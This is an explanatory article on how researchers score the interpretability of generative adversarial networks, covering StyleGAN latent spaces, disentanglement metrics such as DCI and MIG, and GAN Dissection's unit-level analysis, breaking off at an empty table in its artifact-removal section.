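# Scoring the Interpretability of Generative Adversarial Networks

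## What a GAN learns and what it means to understand it

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a machine-learning system that produces new images resembling those in a training set. Its generator, a neural network, turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into a picture. Changing these numbers changes the picture, so that a face might turn, gain glasses, or become someone else's. Researchers who study the interpretability of GANs want to know whether a person can tell which numbers control which features, and they have proposed many scores to measure this. What such a score could measure depends on what training requires of the generator, which is less than one might expect.

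### How training works

Training pits the generator against a second network, the discriminator, which receives an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training set. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, compares the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police. At each step the training program draws one small batch of real images and one batch of latent codes. The codes come from a fixed, simple distribution, typically a bell curve for each entry. The generator turns the codes into images and the discriminator judges both batches. The program then nudges the weights of both networks, the discriminator's so that real images score closer to 1 and generated ones closer to 0, the generator's so that its images score closer to 1. In the simplest version the two networks pull a single quantity in opposite directions:

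$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $x$ is a real image, $z$ a latent code, $G(z)$ the image the generator makes from it, and $D$ the discriminator's output. If both networks have enough capacity, the game has an equilibrium at which generated images follow the same distribution as the training images and the discriminator can do no better than output 1/2 for every image.

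A trained generator makes an image in a single pass. Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over many steps, have since overtaken GANs. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, puts diffusion systems ahead at following written instructions and gives one-step speed and fine-grained control through the latent code as the two reasons for still using a GAN. Speed is becoming a weaker reason, since *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports record one-step results on a standard benchmark with a generator from outside the GAN family. Adversarial training is also used in other systems. *ROAD* (2026), for example, compresses a many-step diffusion model into a one-step generator using only a GAN objective. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) argues that GANs built on the transformer architecture can still catch up.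 For now, control is the more distinctive reason to use a GAN, but it is useful only if someone can find which numbers in the latent code to change.

### What the training objective leaves out

A factor of variation is a property that differs between images and that a person could name, such as pose, hair colour or the presence of glasses. Ideally, each latent dimension (each entry of the code) would control at most one factor. A code's disentanglement is the degree to which this holds. The converse property, that each factor is captured by a single dimension, is called completeness.

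The formula above does not require either. The code appears only inside $G(z)$, and the discriminator receives only the image. *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) notes that the objective does not restrict how the generator uses its random input.

Suppose the seventh latent dimension of a trained generator controls smiling, and every code is rotated by the same amount before it enters the generator. Rotation leaves a standard bell-curve distribution unchanged, so the images follow the same distribution and are no easier for the discriminator to tell from real ones. But the smile now depends on a mixture of many dimensions, none of which means anything alone. Statisticians have long known this problem from factor analysis. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) explains that infinitely many sets of factors fit the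 data equally well, so the data give no basis for choosing one.

Chen and colleagues tested whether a generator would use its code in an interpretable way without being rewarded for it. They trained GANs on handwritten digits and gave the generator an extra input with ten possible values, alongside a helper network trained to recover that value from the finished image. When they added a reward for successful recovery, the information in the image about the extra input rose to about 2.30, the maximum for ten equally likely values, and the ten values came to correspond largely to the ten digits. An ordinary GAN with the same helper but no reward made little use of the input, and varying it had no effect on the images that the researchers could name. The test covered one dataset and a narrow range of networks, and Chen and colleagues allow that another architecture might do better, though they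 had not seen one that did.

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) argue in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* that training can also make a GAN's latent code harder to interpret. Their example is a training set with no long-haired men. If one latent dimension ran from feminine to masculine and another from short hair to long, some codes would produce long-haired men, and the discriminator would recognise those images as fake. The generator therefore has to warp the mapping from codes to images until no code produces them, and straight lines through the latent space then no longer track single factors. The argument depends on the codes coming from a fixed distribution, which suggested a way to avoid the problem.

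### One face generator, and three things to score

Karras and colleagues built the StyleGAN family of generators on this idea. The second version, StyleGAN2, generates faces of 1024 by 1024 pixels when trained on 70,000 portraits from Flickr. A good deal of interpretability work has used it as a test bed.

A mapping network converts the random code $z$ into a second list of 512 numbers, $w$, which the image-making layers use in its place. The space of all such lists is W. Because $w$ need not follow a preset distribution, the mapping network can undo distortions that such a distribution forces on the input space, Z. Each layer learns its own conversion from $w$ to a set of style parameters, one for each channel. A channel is one of the many grids of numbers that a layer computes in parallel. All the style parameters together make up the style space, S. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020),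 in *StyleSpace Analysis*, count 9,088 of them, of which 6,048 act on the channels that build up the image and the rest on blocks that convert the result to colour.

Researchers have scored the interpretability of such a generator in three places. One is the latent dimension, a single entry of $z$, $w$ or the style parameters. Single entries of $w$ are mostly hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues find that each usually changes several attributes at once, which they explain by its influence on the style parameters of entire layers.

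Another is the direction, a straight line through latent space that may change many entries together. InterFaceGAN finds directions in W from roughly 10,000 images that have an attribute and 10,000 that lack it. GANSpace uses no labels. It finds the directions along which codes vary most, and a person then inspects the results and decides what each direction does. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, moving along InterFaceGAN's lipstick direction sometimes turned the face into a different person's, and moving along GANSpace's lightened the skin.

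The last is the unit, one channel inside the generator. In the GAN Dissection method, researchers switch units off and see which objects disappear from the picture. In StyleGAN2, each style parameter sets the strength of one channel, so for the 6,048 parameters that build the image, a dimension of S and a unit are nearly the same thing. Some have very specific effects. For example, channel 501 of layer 6 controls the smile, channel 286 of layer 11 turns hair grey, and channel 288 of layer 3 adds glasses.

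Wu and colleagues looked for such channels for 26 facial attributes and found at least one for 16 of them. The other ten, including "young" and "high cheekbones", had none. Their explanation is that these attributes occur together with others in the training photographs. For example, age shows up as wrinkles, glasses and grey hair, each of which has its own channel. One could call this a failure of the generator, or say that "young" was never a single factor. Anyone who designs a score has to decide between these interpretations, and usually does so by choosing which attributes to include.

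### Good images can have unreadable codes

The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A pretrained classifier converts real and generated images into lists of features, and FID is the distance between the means and covariances of the two sets, with 0 being a perfect match. FID is imperfect even as a measure of quality. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) shows models that have low FIDs but produce clearly distorted images.

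The FID depends on the images alone, so it cannot measure how the code is organised. Karras and colleagues computed both the FID and a separability score. The separability score measures, across 40 attributes, how cleanly a flat boundary through the latent space divides codes whose images have an attribute from codes whose images lack it. Lower is better for both measures.

| Generator | Space scored | FID | Separability |
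|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, no mapping network | Z | 5.25 | 10.78 |
| Traditional, 8-layer mapping network | Z | 4.87 | 170.29 |
| Traditional, 8-layer mapping network | W | 4.87 | 6.52 |
| Style-based, no mapping network | Z | 5.06 | 9.88 |
| Style-based, 8-layer mapping network | W | 4.40 | 3.79 |

The second and third rows describe the same generator making the same set of images. It scores far worse than the plain network in the first row when read through its input code, but better when read through W. Adding the mapping network improved the images but made the input code much harder to read. Image quality and readability are different quantities, though they are not always at odds, since the last row is the best on both.

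Moran and Aragam call the first goal generation, where one judges a model by how closely its outputs match the true distribution of the data and ignores the hidden variables. They call the second understanding, where one judges the hidden variables themselves and the function that turns them into data. Models with quite different hidden variables can produce identical distributions, so success at generation does not establish understanding, and Moran and Aragam observe that generation has made remarkable progress without it. Their examples are other kinds of generative model, but a GAN's generator is also a function from hidden variables to images, so the rotation argument applies to it directly.

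They are wary of explaining a model after training, because the explanation may misdescribe what the model computes, and they would rather build interpretable models from the start. Most scoring of GANs relies on explaining the model after training. It also has a more modest goal, which is perhaps a partial defence, since the typical score measures whether parts of the generator correspond to properties that people can name and leaves open whether those properties are the true causes of the data.

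### Why anyone wants a number

The older way to show that a latent space made sense was to print a row of images made from codes along a line between two points. Karras and colleagues objected that such rows don't allow a quantitative comparison of generators. It is also easy to show only the best rows.

A numerical score also helps within a single training run. Karras and colleagues tracked the FID and a measure of how much the image changes for a tiny step in the code, where a smaller change suggests a less tangled space. Late in training, the FID was still improving while the second measure slowly got worse. Someone who needs to edit faces might therefore do better with an earlier saved version of the network than with the last one, which they would keep if they watched only the FID.

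The most interesting use of these scores is to test claims about architecture. Karras and colleagues concluded that the traditional design is inferior to the style-based one in every way. Their separability figures do favour the style-based generator, which scores 3.79 against 10.78 for the traditional one (lower is better). But without a mapping network the style-based generator scores 9.88, only slightly better than the traditional one, and a traditional generator with a mapping network scores 6.52. On this measure, most of the gain seems to come from the mapping network, which a row of sample images could not have shown.

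### Scores built for a different kind of model

Many of the available scores were originally designed for variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE trains two networks together, an encoder that maps an image to a distribution over latent codes and a decoder that maps a code back to an image. Training maximises a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to the data. The encoder makes scoring straightforward, because a researcher can encode images from a dataset that records the size, position and colour of every object, then compare the codes with the recorded values.

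A GAN has no encoder, and its generator only turns codes into images. Karras and colleagues therefore judged the existing disentanglement measures, which need an encoder to turn images back into codes, unsuitable. They could have trained one separately, but did not want to put effort into a component that the finished system would not contain. A poor score might also then be due to the encoder rather than the generator.

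The alternative is to run the generator forwards and label its outputs. Wu and colleagues generated faces from 500,000 random codes and used 40 pretrained classifiers to label them for attributes such as smiling and grey hair. They dropped attributes that were too rare or too common, which left 31, and for each of these kept only the images with the most confident positive and negative classifications. They then measured how well the codes predicted the labels and which dimensions were useful for the predictions. Disentanglement, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.31 for Z, 0.54 for W and 0.75 for the style space. Completeness, on the same scale, was 0.21, 0.57 and 0.87 respectively.

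These figures agree with what Wu and colleagues saw when they moved single channels by hand. But the labels come from classifiers that have entanglements of their own. Wu and colleagues report that the lipstick classifier typically detects lipstick on a woman's face but might miss it on a man's. A dimension that changed only the apparent sex of the face could then register as changing the lipstick too, which would lower the generator's score because of an error in the classifier.

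## Scores that compare latent dimensions with known factors

The disentanglement and completeness figures for StyleGAN2 follow a method from *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018). Researchers call it DCI, after its three coefficients: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. It compares a model's latent code with ground-truth factors, whose true values are known for every image, usually because a program drew the images. Eastwood and Williams, for instance, rendered 200,000 pictures of a teapot and recorded the two viewing angles and three colour values used for each.

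### From codes to an importance matrix

Suppose a model has $L$ latent dimensions and the images vary in $K$ known factors. The researcher collects the latent code of every image and trains one predictor per factor to estimate that factor's value from the whole code.

The predictor must provide a measure of how much each latent dimension contributed. Eastwood and Williams used two kinds of predictor that do, the lasso and the random forest. A lasso is a linear regression with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. Once all inputs and targets have the same variance, the absolute value of a weight gives the importance of its dimension. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which sorts the images by a series of thresholds on single latent dimensions. The importance of a dimension is the share of thresholds applied to it. Both methods produce a matrix $R$ with one row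 per latent dimension and one column per factor, where $R_{ik}$ is the importance of dimension $i$ for predicting factor $k$.

Disentanglement comes from the rows. Dividing a row by its sum turns it into proportions $P_{ik}$, and the score of dimension $i$ depends on how evenly these proportions spread over the factors:

$$P_{ik}=\frac{R_{ik}}{\sum_{m}R_{im}},\qquad H_K(P_i)=-\sum_{k}P_{ik}\log_K P_{ik},\qquad D_i=1-H_K(P_i)$$

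$H_K$ is the entropy, a measure of spread, with the logarithm taken to base $K$ so that its maximum is 1. A dimension that matters for only one factor has $D_i=1$, and one that matters equally for all factors has $D_i=0$.

The overall disentanglement is a weighted average, $\sum_i\rho_i D_i$, in which $\rho_i$ is the sum of row $i$ divided by the sum of the whole matrix. The weights keep nearly useless dimensions from counting for much. When Eastwood and Williams scored principal component analysis, a classical linear method, one of its ten dimensions had a perfect 1.00, but the weighted average was 0.29. An unweighted average would have been 0.39.

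Completeness applies the same calculation to the columns. Dividing column $k$ by its sum gives proportions $\tilde P_{ik}$ over the latent dimensions. The completeness of factor $k$ is $C_k=1-H_L(\tilde P_k)$, where the entropy uses logarithms to base $L$. The overall completeness is the unweighted average over factors.

Informativeness is the predictors' accuracy. Eastwood and Williams report it as an error, so lower is better, and a predictor that always guessed the mean would score 1. Wu and colleagues report classification accuracy, where higher is better. They found that accuracy was high and about equal for StyleGAN2's W and its style space S, although S scored much higher on disentanglement and completeness. The two spaces therefore seem to hold much the same information about the attributes, but S seems to separate the attributes better across its dimensions.

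### A worked example

Take three factors and the following importance matrices, the first two for a code with three dimensions and the last for a code with four:

$$R_{\text{matched}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad R_{\text{mixed}}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12&0\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad R_{\text{duplicated}}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0&0\\\tfrac12&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

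In the matched code every row and every column has a single entry, so disentanglement and completeness are both 1.

In the mixed code, two dimensions each carry half of two factors. Their proportions are ½, ½ and 0, which have an entropy of $\ln 2/\ln 3=0.63$, so each has $D_i=0.37$. The third dimension still scores 1. All three have equal weight, so the average is $(0.37+0.37+1)/3=0.58$. Completeness is also 0.58, because the matrix is symmetric. Rotating two latent dimensions by 45 degrees would produce a matrix like this. A linear predictor could undo the rotation exactly, so informativeness would be perfect, even though changing either dimension by hand would change two properties of the image.

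In the duplicated code, two of the four dimensions encode the same factor. No dimension encodes more than one factor, so disentanglement stays at 1. The duplicated factor has completeness $1-\ln 2/\ln 4=0.5$, and average completeness over the three factors is 0.83.

Sharing a factor between two dimensions lowers completeness less in a larger space, because the base of the logarithm is the number of dimensions. A factor shared evenly between two dimensions has a completeness of 0.37 in a space with three dimensions, 0.89 in W, which has 512, and 0.92 in S, which has 9,088. The larger number of dimensions in S therefore explains only a small part of its advantage over W. If Wu and colleagues used the formula unchanged, their completeness of 0.57 for W corresponds to even sharing among about 15 dimensions, and their 0.87 for S to even sharing among about three.

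### The mutual information gap

DCI requires someone to choose and tune a predictor. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, wanted a score without one. They start from mutual information, the amount by which knowing latent dimension $z_i$ reduces uncertainty about factor $v_k$. It is zero if the two are independent, and for a factor with discrete values it cannot exceed that factor's own entropy, $H(v_k)$. Their mutual information gap (MIG) is the lead of the most informative dimension over the runner-up, averaged over the factors:

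$$\mathrm{MIG}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(v_k)}\Big(I(z_{i(k)};v_k)-\max_{i\neq i(k)}I(z_i;v_k)\Big)$$

Here $i(k)$ is the dimension with the most information about factor $k$. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Chen, Li and colleagues subtract the second-highest value from the highest for each factor, instead of averaging the highest values alone, because the gap shrinks in two cases. In the first, the code is rotated, so several dimensions each hold a fair amount of information about the same factor. In the second, another dimension repeats information that the best one already provides.

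For the mixed code above, the gap is 0 for two factors and 1 for the third. The table also includes a code on which MIG and DCI disagree. In that code, one dimension encodes two factors (its first digit could give the shape and its second the size, for example), another encodes the third factor, and the remaining dimension encodes nothing.

| Code | Disentanglement | Completeness | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
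| Matched | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two dimensions mixed | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| One factor duplicated | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Two factors in one dimension | 0.58 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the MIG score is perfect for a code in which one number controls two properties. *FAVAE* (2019) reports this happening in practice on simple data, where strong regularisation gathered all the factor information in one latent variable and MIG became large. Its experiments therefore excluded such cases. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) concludes that MIG really measures completeness.

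That study trained VAEs on each of eight datasets, using six methods, six settings and 50 random seeds. MIG and DCI disentanglement were generally correlated across the trained models. One reason may be that most of the models either matched dimensions to factors one to one or mixed all the factors across all the dimensions, and in both cases the two scores behave similarly. The scores can still rank individual models very differently. Two VAEs trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes looked about equally disentangled to the eye, but one had the higher MIG (0.66 against 0.33) and the other had the higher DCI disentanglement (0.94 against 0.77).

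Two older scores are named after the models they were introduced with. β-VAE is a VAE with a heavier penalty on its codes, and FactorVAE adds a penalty on statistical dependence between latent dimensions. To compute the β-VAE score, one fixes a randomly chosen factor, draws pairs of images that differ in everything else, and averages the absolute differences between their codes. A linear classifier then predicts the fixed factor from these averages, and its accuracy is the score. Chen, Li and colleagues object that this score does not detect whether each factor lines up with a single dimension. The FactorVAE score detects this by finding the one dimension that varies least, relative to its usual variance, while the factor is fixed. A majority vote then links dimensions to factors. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) explains that some papers call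 this score Z-min. Both scores need batches of images that share a chosen factor and vary in all the others, which are easy to produce with a renderer but usually unavailable in a collection of photographs.

### Two ways to apply the scores to a GAN

All these scores need pairs of codes and factor values, but a GAN supplies only codes. Researchers can label generated images with classifiers, as Wu and colleagues did, which gives exact codes but only estimates of the factors. They can instead start with images whose factors are known and estimate each image's code by inversion, which means finding a code that the generator would turn into that image.

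The effect of labelling errors depends on whether they are random. Errors unrelated to the code make the predictors less accurate, but with enough images the pattern of importances should remain. Errors that follow another attribute, like the lipstick classifier's, add importance in the wrong column and lower disentanglement. Wu and colleagues keep only the most confidently labelled images, which removes some errors of both kinds. This probably also raises informativeness, since ambiguous faces are the hardest to predict.

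Classifiers may also fail on images unlike their training images. *Third Time's the Charm?* (2022) repeated the StyleGAN2 analysis on StyleGAN3, a later version that can also produce faces that are not centred and upright. The attribute classifiers had been trained only on aligned faces, so the researchers gave them artificially realigned versions of the images. The style space again scored highest for both the aligned and the unaligned generator. However, the paper calls the metrics unreliable where the classifiers produce inaccurate attribute values.

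Inversion is simplest for InfoGAN, the GAN whose helper network learns to recover part of the code from the image. Eastwood and Williams fed their rendered teapot images to this network and treated its output as the code. InfoGAN had the best disentanglement of the four models they compared. But the calculation doesn't use the generator, so the score describes how the helper network encodes real images.

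An ordinary GAN has no encoder, so to find the latent code for a given image, one has to train an encoder afterwards or search for a suitable code image by image. If the generator cannot produce the image, the recovered code belongs to a somewhat different one. *Third Time's the Charm?* notes that most StyleGAN inversion methods return a code in an extended space, W+, rather than in W. In W+, each layer can receive its own $w$. Scores for these codes would describe a space from which the generator does not normally sample.

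A VAE's encoder outputs a distribution, and one can score either its mean or a random draw from it. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) computes MIG both ways and reports that the noise in the draws lowers the score. Chen, Li and colleagues defined MIG on random draws, while *A Sober Look* uses means, so MIG values from different papers may not be comparable.

*Semi-Supervised StyleGAN for Disentanglement Learning* (2020) criticises the usual scores for testing the encoder and ignoring how well one can control the generator, so it adds MIG-gen, a version of MIG for the generator. Its own model, trained with a small share of labelled images, had a MIG of 0.81 and a MIG-gen of 0.97 in one test, and 0.70 and 0.75 in another. An encoder-based score can thus be much too low for the generator, by an amount that varies between tests. Labelling the generator's images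 looks like a better way to score it, partly because people can check a sample of the labels by eye.

### Where the scores break

**Unknown factors.** Photographs do not come with a complete list of what varies in them. If a dimension changes both the smile and the background, and the background is not on the list, the dimension's $D_i$ is still 1. A dimension that affects only unlisted properties has almost no weight in the average. A short list therefore tends to raise the score. Eastwood and Williams restrict their framework to synthetic data whose factors can be recovered.

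The disentanglement score can also be high for a code that captures very little. If one dimension records one of three factors and the other dimensions are irrelevant, the score is 1. *Unsupervised Disentanglement with Tensor Product Representations on the Torus* (2022) multiplies the score by the rank of $R$ (the number of independent rows) divided by $K$, which would reduce it to one third in this example.

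Even a complete list of factors can include some that don't fit on a single dimension. The angle from which a teapot is viewed, for example, is circular, so a single number representing it has to jump somewhere as the angle goes full circle. InfoGAN used three dimensions for this angle, two of which resembled a sine and a cosine. The angle's completeness score, computed with a random forest, was 0.59, compared with 0.91 to 0.96 for the other four factors. A better model might not have avoided this, and researchers still disagree about whether scores should require one dimension per factor.

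Correlation between factors can lower MIG even when the code is perfectly organised. Suppose two yes-or-no factors are each present in half of the images and agree in 90% of them, and a code records each factor without error in its own dimension. Each dimension then gives 1 bit of information about its own factor and 0.53 bits about the other, so MIG, which averages the gap between them, is 0.47. DCI handles this case better because each predictor is given the whole code and needs only the dimension for its factor. If that dimension were noisy, however, the predictor would also use the correlated one.

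Chen, Li and colleagues trained models on synthetic faces that varied in two pose angles. They used four sampling schemes, some of which made certain angle combinations up to four times as likely as others. Models trained under these biased schemes were less likely to be disentangled, as measured by MIG, though part of that drop could come from MIG itself.

Attributes in real portraits are more strongly correlated, and researchers do not control the correlations. *InterFaceGAN* (2020) found that age and glasses remained entangled in both Z and W of StyleGAN, although most pairs of attributes had nearly independent boundaries in W. *SC2GAN* (2023) generated corrected samples for sparse regions of W and added them to the original samples. Boundaries learned from the enlarged set allowed attributes to be edited separately. This suggests that the generator could already change these attributes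 separately, and that some of the apparent entanglement came from the researchers' choice of sampled codes.

Eastwood and Williams reported every result with both predictors. The last two columns give the prediction error, where lower is better.

| Model | Disentanglement, lasso | Disentanglement, forest | Completeness, lasso | Completeness, forest | Error, lasso | Error, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
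| Principal components | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

InfoGAN leads β-VAE in disentanglement by 0.09 with the lasso and by 0.01 with the random forest. Its prediction error is the lowest of the four models with the lasso but only third lowest with the forest. The VAEs' codes contain much information that a linear predictor cannot extract.

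The scores in the worked example also depend on the predictor. The example uses importances that sum to 1 for each factor, as a forest's do. If the mixed code came from a 45-degree rotation, a lasso would assign two weights of about 0.71 to each affected factor. The mixed dimensions would then count for more in the average, and disentanglement would be 0.53 instead of 0.58. In the duplicated code, a lasso fits equally well however it splits the weight between the two identical dimensions, so the completeness of that factor could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.

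*DCI-ES* (2022) proposes including this dependence in the result. It adds a coefficient called explicitness, which is better when a less powerful predictor can read the factors from the code, and calculates it from a curve of prediction error against predictor capacity. It also adds a coefficient for the size of the code.

Mutual information can replace the predictor, but the choice affects the results. When *A Sober Look* applied the same formulas to matrices from decision trees, mutual information and a linear classifier, the models ranked in different orders. For one model, the most entangled pair appeared to be object colour and size in the tree-based matrix, but viewing angle and wall colour in the mutual-information matrix. The paper recommends the DCI formula, ideally with both of these matrices.

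The same study shows that one training run reveals little about a training method. The method explained on average 37% of the variance in scores, and the method together with its setting explained 59%. The rest was due to the random seed. Scores were stable when computed from 10,000 labelled images, but much less stable with 100. These results are for VAEs, and GANs may vary as much or more.

### Recent uses and adaptations

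Researchers still use these scores despite their problems. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) reports DCI disentanglement, MIG and the FactorVAE score for a diffusion model, with boosted decision trees as the predictor. *Decafs* (2026), which combines adversarial training with another type of generative model, reports the same three scores and one similar to MIG that measures the gap in predictive accuracy.

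*Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (Saha, Joshi and Whitaker, 2025) compares known factors with directions in latent space instead of single latent dimensions, because in some models nothing makes factors align with single dimensions. To find a factor's direction, the method fixes that factor, varies the others, encodes the resulting images and finds the direction along which the codes vary least. It repeats this for many values of the factor and takes the direction that agrees best with all the results. The paper then computes MIG and an adapted FactorVAE score using these directions.

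The effect can be very large. AVAE is an autoencoder that matches only the overall distribution of its codes to a bell curve. On the dataset of 3D shapes, its MIG rose from 0.08 to 0.67 and its FactorVAE score from 73% to 92%. For β-TCVAE, the VAE variant that Chen, Li and colleagues introduced, MIG rose only from 0.40 to 0.46, and on a second dataset it fell slightly. By ordinary MIG, AVAE ranks only fourth of the seven models on the 3D shapes, although its six directions are nearly perpendicular and moving along each one changes a single property, except that object colour changes slightly with shape.

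Scoring directions suits GANs, since much of the work on editing generated faces already uses them. However, the same labels are used to find the directions and to score them. Eastwood and Williams considered rotating the code to align with the factors but rejected the idea, because they wanted to evaluate models that would have no access to the true factors when in use. The adapted score measures what someone with labels could find in the latent space, which a person with only the generator might never find.

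In *A Controllable Appearance Representation for Flexible Transfer and Editing*, Jimenez-Navarro, Guerrero-Viu and Masia (2025) used two scores, the mutual information ratio (MIR) and the mutual information score (MIS), to decide how many latent dimensions their model should have. The model, a modified FactorVAE, encodes the look of an object's surface and lighting. They trained versions with three to ten dimensions and tracked both scores.

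*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) defines MIR. Each active latent dimension gets a ratio, its highest mutual information with any one factor divided by the sum over all factors. MIR is the average of these ratios, rescaled so that a dimension equally informative about all factors scores 0 and a dimension informative about only one scores 1. It is thus closer to DCI disentanglement than to MIG. For the duplicated code above, MIR is 1 and MIG is 0.67. For a code in which one dimension is equally informative about two factors, MIR is 0.63 and MIG is 1.

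MIS needs no labels, and a lower score is better. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues say it analyses the structure of the latent space, and they cite Claude Shannon's 1948 paper on information theory for the score. It presumably measures how much information the latent dimensions share with one another.

They chose six dimensions as the best balance between the two scores. Larger codes tend to spread the same information across more dimensions, while smaller ones have to combine several properties in one dimension. Two of the six encode hue, two encode the direction of the light, and the other two encode lightness and gloss. Hue is circular, like the teapot's viewing angle, so encoding it in two dimensions is sensible. MIG would probably have penalised this, but MIR does not.

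The final model had an MIR of 0.29, against 0.26 for an unmodified FactorVAE. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* warns that MIR looks low even when disentanglement is nearly perfect, so the comparison is more informative than the value itself. The model's MIS was 0.82, against 0.86 for FactorVAE, a difference smaller than the reported standard deviation of 0.05. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues present the model as learning without labels, but they used MIR, which requires labels, to help determine its size. *A Sober Look* argues against choosing models this way because it can bias comparisons with methods that did not use labels.

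## Scores that look for named visual concepts in the generator

DCI and MIG use only latent codes and factor values, so they don't measure how the generator turns a code into an image. Another group of scores starts from a list of visual concepts, such as "tree" or "smiling". A second network detects these concepts in generated images, and the researcher then identifies which units, directions or latent dimensions correspond to each concept.

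### Matching units to concepts

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) scored the individual units of Progressive GANs that generate pictures of rooms and churches. Progressive GANs are predecessors of StyleGAN. The 2025 survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* still presents the method.

A unit's activation map is a small grid of numbers showing how active the unit is at each position. The method enlarges this map to the size of the image and keeps the positions where the value exceeds a threshold, which gives a mask. A segmentation network, which assigns the pixels of an image to classes, produces another mask showing where it finds a concept such as a table. The score is the area the masks share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. This is their intersection over union (IoU):

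$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,|M_u(z)\cap S_c(G(z))|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,|M_u(z)\cup S_c(G(z))|}$$

Here $M_u$ is the mask of unit $u$ and $S_c$ is the mask of concept $c$. Because the score averages over random codes before dividing, any activity of the unit in images without the concept enlarges the denominator. For each pair of unit and concept, Bau and colleagues use separate images to choose the threshold that makes the unit's mask most informative about the segmentation.

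Their segmentation network covers 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. They also split each object into top, bottom, left and right halves. A unit takes the label of the concept it matches best, and it counts as interpretable if the IoU exceeds 0.05 and the pixel accuracy exceeds 0.75.

An IoU of 0.05 is a low threshold, because two masks of equal area can meet it while sharing less than 10% of that area. The published examples score much higher. One unit in a dining-room generator matches tables of many colours, materials and shapes with an IoU of 0.34, which for masks of equal area means sharing about half. But each unit is compared with hundreds of concepts, so some units may pass by chance.

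Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Units of GANs*, a short account of the same work, give the counts for several layers of a living-room generator:

| Layer | Units | Match an object | Match a part | Match a material | Share of units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 512 | 86 | 149 | 10 | 48% |
| 7 | 256 | 59 | 48 | 9 | 45% |
| 10 | 128 | 19 | 8 | 11 | 30% |

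Only two units in layer 1 pass, so the criteria exclude most units in at least one layer, although the maps in that layer are also very coarse. Most of the units that match whole objects are in the middle layers.

The count can also serve as a score for the whole generator. For three versions of a bedroom generator, it rose from 167 to 189 to 226 as image quality improved. Three closely related models are too few to establish a rule, and Bau and colleagues say they did not design the method to compare the quality of GANs. They also found that the count rose during training, whereas Karras and colleagues found that StyleGAN's latent space became more tangled late in training. The experiments used different generators, but units may become easier to name while the latent space becomes harder to interpret.

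### Switching units off and on

A high IoU shows only that a unit is active where the concept appears. A unit that is active wherever there are trees might control the light on the leaves, or later layers might not use its output. In either case, switching it off would leave the trees in place, so its label wouldn't help someone who wanted to remove them.

Bau and colleagues therefore add an intervention. They set the activations of a group of units $U$ to zero, which gives an image $x_a$, and separately force them to a high value, which gives an image $x_i$. The high value is each unit's average activation where the concept is present. The average causal effect is the difference in how much of the concept the segmentation network finds:

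$$\delta_{U\to c}=\mathbb{E}[S_c(x_i)]-\mathbb{E}[S_c(x_a)]$$

The effect of a set of units on a concept is the share of the image the concept covers with the units on, minus its share with them off. Dividing this difference by the concept's usual share makes rare and common concepts comparable. Suppose trees normally cover 10% of the pixels, but 2% with the units off and 25% with the units on. The effect is 0.23, or 2.3 after the division. It would be close to 0 for units that match trees but do not produce them.

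Objects tend to depend on several units, and there are too many combinations of units to try them all. The method instead gives each unit a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the method intervenes on it. The IoU scores provide the starting weights, which are then adjusted to increase the causal effect while keeping the weights small. Bau and colleagues then keep the 20 units with the largest weights.

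In a conference-room generator, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on the units chosen. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned that some objects are required in some scenes. If so, even correctly chosen units may have only a small causal effect.

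The effect of switching units on also depends on the location. Forcing the door units on at one position in a church scene could add a door to a building, in a size and style that suited it, but not to the sky or a tree. The change spread through the later layers in both cases, but it was weaker near sky and trees. The average causal effect is taken over all positions, including those where the units don't produce a door, so it is a poor measure of how reliably someone could add a door to a suitable wall.

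### The artifact experiment

The most striking result of the intervention method concerns faults in the images. For each of the 512 units in layer 4 of a bedroom generator, the researchers looked at the ten images, out of 1,000, that activated it most. In about ten minutes they found 20 units associated with visible artifacts. They switched these off and compared the result with switching off 20 random units. The two papers describe the same procedure but report different figures:

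| Measure | 2018 paper | 2019 account |
|---|---|---|
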